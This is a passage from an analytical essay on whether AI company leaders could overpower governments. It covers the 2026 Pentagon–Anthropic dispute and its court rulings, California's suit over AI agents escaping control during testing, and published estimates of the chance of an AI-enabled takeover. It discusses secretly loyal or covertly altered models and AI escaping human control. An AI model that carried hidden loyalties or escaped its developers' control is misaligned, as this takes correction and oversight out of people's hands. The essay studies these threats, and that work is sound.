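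The scenario depends on governments no longer needing their citizens' taxes. Hadshar compares a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, a stable democracy, but about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, or because it never depended on oil as heavily. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions might not protect a country whose revenue came almost entirely from AI.

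The comparison with the Gulf states gives a reason to think that rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes will neglect them, but not that companies will control the government. In the Gulf, the ruling families control the oil companies. A government that relied on AI revenue might similarly take over the AI companies and become a dictatorship. For the executives to hold power instead, the government would also have to be unable to run the AI without them, or so reliant on their advice that it never tried.

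### What AI would add to ordinary lobbying

Qureshi objected in the interview that much of this sounds familiar. Companies already lobby, rich people already influence what the public reads, and earlier waves of automation also enriched factory owners. Yet even the richest people cannot simply decide major policies. Hadshar largely agrees about the present. She said that if AI never improved, she would expect companies' influence to stay within the historical range.

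She expects two things to change. First, ordinary people would lose the power to refuse. If AI did all valuable work, they could no longer pressure a government by striking. They might still receive generous payments, but only as long as those in charge chose to make them.

Second, money would buy far more, because a billionaire with enough compute could run more copies of an AI instead of recruiting people. A lobbying campaign could then assign the equivalent of a large full-time team to each member of Congress, to study the member's interests, write tailored arguments and offer help with re-election. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody yet knows how well such persuasion would work, because people may already be good at resisting it.

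Lobbyists today also face opponents who have their own advisers. In Hadshar's scenario, officials drafting a rule, journalists checking it and voters asking what it means might all consult AI from the company the rule is meant to restrain. This would be much less dangerous if several suppliers competed or if outsiders could test the models for bias.

Qureshi also pointed out that retired and unemployed people keep the vote because societies have come to believe that everyone should have a say. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people do not live in democracies and that beliefs could change quickly once AI shaped much of what people read. Her reply shows that this belief might fail to protect the vote, but gives little reason to expect that it will.

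The 2026 midterms count against the scenario, at least for now, because people noticed the industry's power and voted against it. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. But the scenario assumes that voters would lose their jobs and any sources of information that the companies do not control, and these voters still had both. The US government also still depends on their taxes. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of its revenue.

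## Can governments still compel an AI company to obey?

Even an AI owner with friends in government is on some state's territory, along with his staff and most of his machines. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has many ways to put pressure on them. These differ mainly in how fast they work and who has to approve them.

### What a state can do to a company on its soil

Arrest is the quickest way for a government to make a company's leaders obey. US federal officers can arrest someone for a serious crime as soon as they have enough evidence, and they can usually search an office once a judge has signed a warrant. Money and connections don't prevent this. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the biggest donors in the 2022 US elections. Police in the Bahamas arrested him at America's request a month after FTX collapsed, and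 a New York jury convicted him less than a year later.

Antitrust law, which broke up Standard Oil, is far slower. The government sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020 and sued Meta two months later. Google lost at trial but kept its Chrome browser, and Meta won. A federal appeals court will hear arguments in both cases in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The cases have already taken six years, and an AI company could become a very different company in that time.

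The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets a president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also direct scarce materials, which could include chips, to particular users. Neither power requires a vote or court order. President Trump used the Act in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the first ones reached hospitals within a month, although the company had already started work on them. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. It is less clear whether a president could use it to make a company retrain a model or sell it on different terms.

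The government has less control over chips and electricity at home than it appears to have. The Commerce Department can tell a chipmaker by letter that it needs a licence to export a product, effective immediately, but export rules don't stop one American company from selling to another. Emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep power flowing, and courts can limit even that use. Goldberg (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court stood by its decision to void an Energy Department order that kept a Michigan coal plant open. The department had first ordered the plant to stay open in May 2025, so the government kept it running for months before losing in court.

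The US government needs Congress's approval to nationalise a company. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without Congress. When Congress agrees, a takeover can be quick. In July 2008 it passed a law that let a regulator take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, and the regulator did so within six weeks. The constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. At its November listing, Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion, more than a quarter of a year's federal spending. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes taking over the companies after investors lose faith in them, when the price would be lower. Even after a takeover, the government could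 not force the researchers to stay.

| Power | Who has to agree | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest or search | Usually a judge | Hours or days | Needs evidence of a crime |
| Freezing or seizing assets | Usually a court | Days or weeks | Needs a link to a crime, a debt or sanctions |
| New tax | Congress | Months or years | Lobbyists can block it |
| Antitrust break-up | The courts | Six years or more | The company keeps growing meanwhile |
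| Procurement ban | A cabinet secretary | Days to order, about six months to carry out | Mainly hurts companies that sell to the government |
| Defense Production Act order | The president | Days or weeks | May not cover changes to a product |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | The same day | Apply only to exports |
| Emergency electricity order | The Energy Department | The same day | Meant to keep power on |
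| Nationalisation | Congress | Weeks in a crisis, otherwise much longer | Owners must receive compensation, and staff can leave |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to make a leading AI company change its terms, and the company refused. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

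Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

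The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

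The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

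Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done the most damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and supply Anthropic with compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. If the government had enforced the ban literally, Anthropic could have lost most of the machines it runs on.

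Officials continued to deal with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, e-mailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws.

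### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each of the laws Hegseth had used. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's announcement, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the contractors' boycott. The law in her case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

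Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it could choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic responded that it wanted to keep working productively with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The evidence in her case also showed that Anthropic had little control over models it had already delivered. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, change the model or switch it off. Only the contract prevented the forbidden uses. Government lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. They argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivering it, which is close to the worry about secret loyalties. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before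 using it, but the government did not explain why those tests would miss such a change.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court handling the case under the second law, refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

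On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The law at issue covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not because of anything Anthropic had said publicly. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now punish any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked, according to the National Law Review. The same article points out that even the ability to cut off customers who don't pay could make a software company a supply-chain risk.

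The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and found them minor. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

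Both rulings remain in force. Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the contractors' boycott, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

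The government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

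### How much the government achieved

The government removed Claude from most of its classified work but did not get the unrestricted version it had asked for. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and its revenue grew during the dispute, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter it took in about $185 million a day, so the whole $200 million contract was worth little more than one day's revenue.

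The company's growth doesn't show that the original ban was harmless, because Lin suspended it so soon. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about it, and one partner had switched to a rival model for a government contract. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures took full effect. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage, since investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion by the time of its ruling. Lin thought the company had prospered because her order had restored its position.

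A federal judge protected Anthropic; the company did not overpower the Pentagon. The judge's orders matter only because the rest of the government obeys them. A company leader who planned to defy the state could not count on that protection. In a country without independent courts, Anthropic would probably have had to give in or close.

The Pentagon also had less need to compel Anthropic because other suppliers were willing to accept its terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If only one company had AI good enough for the job, excluding it would hurt the armed forces, and officials would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress to authorize a takeover. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how a state would deal with a company far ahead of all its rivals.

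The Pentagon had more physical control over Claude than Ukraine had over Starlink. Musk could cut off Starlink remotely, but the Pentagon already had Claude running on systems that Anthropic could not reach. The Pentagon could have ignored its contract, and Anthropic might never have known. Anthropic's main leverage was that it could withhold its next model, and that would matter much more if AI progress sped up sharply.

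### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The suit concerns how OpenAI develops AI, not its terms of sale. Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, CBS News' *California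 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

Before the suit began, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, can therefore give a government a much fuller picture than a company's own reports. Other states also used subpoenas. Alabama announced one in August, about six weeks after the break-in, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

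The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and California has sued two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes. But California courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. They made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million for its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation.

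A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than a fine, because it would change what happens inside the company. But such an order could take years, because the state has to prove its case and OpenAI can appeal.

### Do AI researchers underrate governments?

People who write about AI takeovers usually know AI companies much better than they know governments, so their scenarios track the company's research month by month but give the government little to do until the plot requires it. In Forethought's robot-army story, the government acts only once the factories are running, and in Kastner's story, it hands most of its own work to one company's AI.

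Actual officials have been much quicker to see a company as a rival. In February 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an ultimatum over two clauses in a contract, and within three days banned it across all federal agencies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, although it had only refused to sell its product for two purposes. A government that reacts this strongly to a contract dispute would probably act if it learned that a chief executive was preparing a coup.

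Governments can also recruit informants among a company's staff, tap its executives' phones with a judge's permission, and offer immunity to the first plotter who talks, though the scenarios rarely include these methods. Presidents, generals and intelligence chiefs have spent their careers competing for power, and most would not give it up to a software executive just because his AI gave them good advice.

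In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligent AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that it would not leave something so important for national security to a start-up. The leading companies were still private in December 2026, but his prediction could still come true.

The argument is strongest against scenarios that depend on the government watching a company grow dangerous for years and doing nothing. It is weaker when the government doesn't know what is happening or when its leaders benefit from it.

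### Why a strong state might still fail to act

Most of the powers in the table only help once somebody notices a problem. Even OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face break-in until it was over. California served its subpoena on 30 September, 11 weeks after the break-in ended. That is fast for an investigation, but if AI were speeding up research tenfold, 11 weeks would bring as much progress as more than two years do at today's pace. A leader hiding a plot would also disclose less than OpenAI did about an accident.

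Legal protections could slow the government further. Anthropic got a court order against the ban within a month, and a company with worse intentions could also ask for one. But judges can let the government act before a hearing if the matter is urgent. Judge Lin ruled against the government partly because it hadn't shown that urgency. The government would have a much better case if it had real evidence of a plot.

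Dependence can make officials hesitate even when they know enough to act. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude and was using it to fight a war in the meantime. California's budget now depends partly on the AI industry. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, so dependence on this scale does not rule out action. But he did not try to shut the company down, and a governor probably would not support that while the state relied on the money.

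The hardest case is when the government doesn't want to stop the company. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic imposed too many limits on military AI, and officials used their power to get limits removed. A company leader who gave a president everything he asked for might never face that power. The president and his appointees take the first step in using most of the federal powers in the table, so an alliance with them would protect the leader from nearly all of those.

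State governments and private citizens could still sue, as California did. Congress could investigate if the president's party did not control it or was willing to defy him. They act more slowly than the president, and none of them commands the army or the FBI. A company leader working with the president would therefore be much more dangerous than one acting alone.

### States without a frontier company

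China has even more control over its AI companies than the United States does. A 2017 law requires all organisations to assist the country's intelligence work, and the government's treatment of Jack Ma shows that a Chinese court could do little for an owner who resisted. A Chinese company's best defence is to be useful to the government, whereas an American company can delay its government in court for months.

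Almost all other states lack a leading AI company to raid. They can still fine a foreign company or block its services, and sometimes that is enough to make it comply. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked Musk's social network, X, which had defied court orders and closed its office in the country. The court also froze Starlink's local bank accounts to help collect X's fines. Within six weeks X had complied, paid about $5 million and returned. Also in August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his private jet landed near Paris. Telegram, which is based in Dubai, later agreed to give more user data to authorities who made valid legal requests.

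Brazil could do without X because people had other social networks, but a country whose hospitals, banks and tax office ran on one foreign company's AI would seriously harm itself by blocking it. The European Union can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, which would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI. The threat of a fine works as long as the company wants to keep selling in Europe and European governments believe they could manage without the company.

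The company can also cut off the country, or its home government can make it do so. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of sanctions that the European Union had imposed but India had not. Nayara lost access to its e-mail until it sued in Delhi and Microsoft restored the service. Earlier that year the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, which the Trump administration scrapped before it took effect. The buyers had little say in either decision.

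Some of these states have leverage of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. Either government could hurt every American AI company by stopping exports, though both depend on the United States for their security and would be very reluctant to try. Estonia has no comparable leverage. If an AI company cut Estonia off, its government could run downloaded models some months behind the best ones, provided it had enough chips, or ask the European Union or Washington to intervene.

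## How likely is it that an AI company leader takes control?

No company leader has tried to seize a state with AI, so nobody can work out the odds from past attempts. The probabilities researchers have published are personal judgements, and each comes with conditions that people tend to leave out when they repeat the number.

### A very small group in control

The most detailed estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay by a writer called nonplus, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. That figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) arrives this century, and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

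Heads of government account for most of the 23 per cent. In the two likeliest routes, an authoritarian state gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader forms an alliance with one of the top AI companies. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could stop it. An autocrat has no government above him, and a president who joins forces with a company removes that obstacle.

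The 8 per cent applies only if both conditions hold. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it will be obedient if it does. Both conditions then hold in 40 per cent of cases, and the company-leader routes add about 3 percentage points to the reader's overall estimate. The reader would still have to add something for cases the essay leaves out, such as a leader who takes power with AI that is weaker than superintelligence or only mostly obedient.

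The essay describes its ranges as wide. Its figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so the model adds no evidence beyond those inputs. It is useful for checking whether someone's guess about the total fits their guesses about the parts, but guesses that fit together can still be wrong.

Team members at the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They thought the chance would be higher if they also counted several people seizing power together. The project published the 2 to 20 per cent range alongside Kastner's story of a chief executive's quiet takeover.

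The 8 per cent falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation. Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, and all three of that study's authors gave feedback on the AI Futures Project's article. People who read one another's drafts are likely to share some mistakes. The tenfold difference within a single team is more telling, because its members presumably know the same arguments.

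Much also depends on the starting probability, so two people could agree about how much a secretly loyal AI would help and still disagree completely about whether to worry. Suppose that subtle manipulation raises the odds tenfold, the most that a sceptical reader of the same article thought likely. A starting probability of one in 1,000 would rise to about 1 per cent, which is below the team's entire range, while a starting probability of 2 per cent would rise to about 17 per cent.

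### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, 272 experts, about 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged how much harm each risk would do by late 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions.

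Concentration of power ranked fourth for severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, behind three risks that tied at 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years. It was among the three most worrying risks for 23.5 per cent of the experts, and only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often.

The 18 per cent covers more than the chance of a coup. The study's definition of this risk covers resources as well as power, including unfair sharing of AI's benefits and rising inequality. A world in which AI companies became enormously rich while obeying every law could fit that definition. The threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low. It includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about five days of US federal spending.

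"Authoritarian lock-in" also counts as a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might rank closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also cite forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as a disaster that killed at least 800 million people. The tournaments' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

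The study gives an average of 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The interval indicates how far the average might move if the researchers had asked a different set of similar experts. It does not measure how much individual experts disagreed or indicate that the true risk probably lies within that range. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who study the concentration of power may well fear it more than others do.

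The comparisons between risks are more informative than any single percentage, because the same kind of people used the same scale throughout. When the experts considered a future in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate of the risk from competition between AI developers fell from 16.6 per cent to 7 per cent, but their estimate of the risk from concentrated power fell only to 11 per cent. One expert said concentrated power was perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, and technical fixes do little to change that.

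### When AI might be able to overthrow a government

Paul Christiano made a more alarming forecast in November 2026. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He also thought it plausible that AI able to overthrow a government was only three, six or 12 months away.

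Two developments that autumn had changed his mind about the speed of progress. AI systems had done very well at research in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR suggested that the pace of progress had roughly doubled over the previous six to 12 months. The data did not surprise Mowshowitz, since METR's review of Anthropic's internal data matched what public benchmarks and Anthropic's employees had already indicated.

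Others expected slower progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that he expected AI to take over all AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and to beat every human at any job in about 2033. He spoke before the results that changed Christiano's view, so he may have updated his forecast since. Tom Davidson, in the ECPS interview, gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. These forecasts differ less than they seem to, because someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year still thinks it will probably take longer.

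The one-in-three estimate concerns what AI could do, and Christiano is mainly worried about AI that escapes human control. On the podcast he put the risk of losing control of AI within a year at more than 10 per cent if developers do not slow down. If that happened, no company leader would be in charge either, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely has to give a lower probability to a takeover by a human.

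A company leader could use such AI to attack his own government only if it obeyed him and he was willing to attack. He would also have to act before the government or a rival company had AI that could defend against his. If Christiano is right about the timing, the chance that a leader uses superintelligence to overthrow a government within a year is at most one in three, and could easily be a hundred times smaller.

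Although several of the published figures look alike, they answer different questions.

| Source | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, and AI obeys its operators | About 23% |
| nonplus | A company leader does so without a head of government | The same | About 8% |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | AI itself does not take over | 2–20% |
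| Saeri and colleagues | Concentrated power or inequality causes a catastrophe by late 2030 | No extra precautions | 18% |
| Saeri and colleagues | The same | Cost-effective precautions | 11% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence exists within a year | Development does not slow | About 33% |
| Christiano | Humans lose control of AI within a year | Development does not slow | More than 10% |
| Davidson | An intelligence explosion begins within five years | None | Perhaps 50% |

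Only the 8 per cent and 2–20 per cent figures are about a company leader taking power, so averaging them with the others would be meaningless.

### How the arithmetic can mislead

To take control, a company leader has to get AI far ahead of everyone else's, make it obey him alone, decide to use it against the state, act before anyone stops him, and keep power afterwards. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. At 70 per cent a step it is about 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is about 59 per cent.

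Nobody can reliably tell a 50 per cent chance from a 70 per cent chance on questions like these, yet using one rather than the other at every step changes the overall estimate more than fivefold. A forecaster can unintentionally reach a low overall probability by giving a cautious figure at each step.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump an even chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won. Silver's figures for the later stages should have been higher, because surviving the first few would have shown that Trump was stronger than Silver had assumed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

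The steps towards a company takeover could be linked in the same way. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI progress suddenly jumps, and that each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success if it does and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is about 30 per cent, because they tend to succeed together. Multiplying the five chances as if the steps were independent would give only 3 per cent.

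The leader's decision to try is probably also linked to the other steps. Someone who would never risk prison for a one-in-ten chance of ruling a country might be tempted if his AI predicted almost certain success. Other links work in the opposite direction. A very large lead makes a takeover easier but also gives the government a stronger reason to act early, so simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps could overstate the danger.

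Other routes to a takeover raise the total chance. In his introduction, Kastner describes the quiet takeover as one of a few plausible scenarios that he considered about equally likely. If there were three independent routes, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9 per cent. If the routes all depended on the same thing, such as one company getting far ahead, and so tended to succeed or fail together, the chance would be closer to 3 per cent.

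The same problem arises when people combine risks. Experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, because they did not ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably linked.

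### The case against putting a number on it

Some critics think people should stop producing such probabilities. The Breakthrough Journal published an essay called *p(Doom) Is Stupid*; "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but they spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims about the environment. That taught them to distrust the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They want people to examine the actual paths to disaster, which they think usually resemble familiar risks more than people admit.

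One of their examples is a 2025 RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The critics ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also build more warheads. An estimate that combined RAND's two conclusions would look rigorous but rest on contradictory assumptions.

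Their complaint is a weaker reason to ignore takeovers by people, because they argue that the debate's focus on AI with its own goals has distracted from the more obvious danger of humans misusing AI. A company leader who used obedient AI to seize power would be an extreme case of that misuse.

Christiano concedes that there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to draw on, so any figure is a subjective opinion. He accepts that other people might say 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Nobody will be able to check most of these estimates soon. A weather forecaster who says 30 per cent every day quickly finds out whether it rains on about 30 per cent of those days, but whether a small group ends up controlling the future will be settled only once. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to test, and by the end of 2027 it will be clear whether superintelligence arrived within Christiano's year.

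The usual argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that words hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

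The estimates for a company takeover are useful in the same limited way. "Unlikely" could mean one in 1,000 or one in ten, and a government would have reason to respond very differently to the two. Nonplus's separate figures for each route also show that the main concern in the essay is heads of government, which a general warning about powerful AI companies would have hidden. But "about one in four" would have been as useful as 23 per cent, without suggesting that anyone could tell 23 per cent from 20.

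### What the estimates depend on most

The most important assumption behind the 8 per cent is probably that a government would notice a dangerous company and stop it. If the government defeated only three out of five serious attempts instead of four, the leader's chance of success would double, and the 8 per cent would become 16. Someone who thinks a secretly loyal AI could escape every inspection should give a much higher figure than someone who expects an informant to go to the police.

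The AI's obedience matters almost as much. Better methods of controlling AI make it less likely to act against everyone, but they also give a power-hungry leader a more reliable tool. If the chance that superintelligence is obedient rose from 50 to 90 per cent and nothing else changed, the risk of a company leader taking control would nearly double. The risk would grow less if the same methods let outsiders check whose orders a model follows.

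The speed of AI progress affects both how far one company can get ahead and how long everyone else has to respond. Greenblatt said that once AI did all AI research, it would probably beat humans at every job within a year. A year is longer than the US government took to ban Anthropic's products but far shorter than a typical antitrust case. If the same change took a decade, rivals would have time to catch up and legislatures to pass laws.

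A leader also has to want power enough to risk everything for it. Kastner's article leaves readers to decide how doubtful that assumption is. The team's range for the real world has to allow for leaders who would never try, so an estimate of 20 per cent implies at least a one-in-five chance that some chief executive would get the opportunity and take it. Readers who find that too high have a reason to prefer the lower end of the range. On the other hand, several people may lead the top company in the years when a takeover is possible, and only one of them would have to be willing to try.

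The answer also depends on what counts as a company leader taking control. The 8 per cent estimate excludes leaders who share power with a head of government, although nonplus considers such an alliance one of the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group. Including these leaders would raise the estimate well above 8 per cent, but to no more than 23 per cent.

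## What could limit private power without creating an unchecked state?

A government could take over the leading AI companies to prevent any owner from rivalling it, but its leader would then command AI that no company or court could match. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thinks full or partial nationalisation is much likelier than a company overpowering a state, and expects it to give the executive branch great influence over the AI's goals. In nonplus's estimates, most of the danger of rule by a tiny group already comes from heads of government. Useful limits therefore have to bind heads of government as well as company leaders.

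### State or private control

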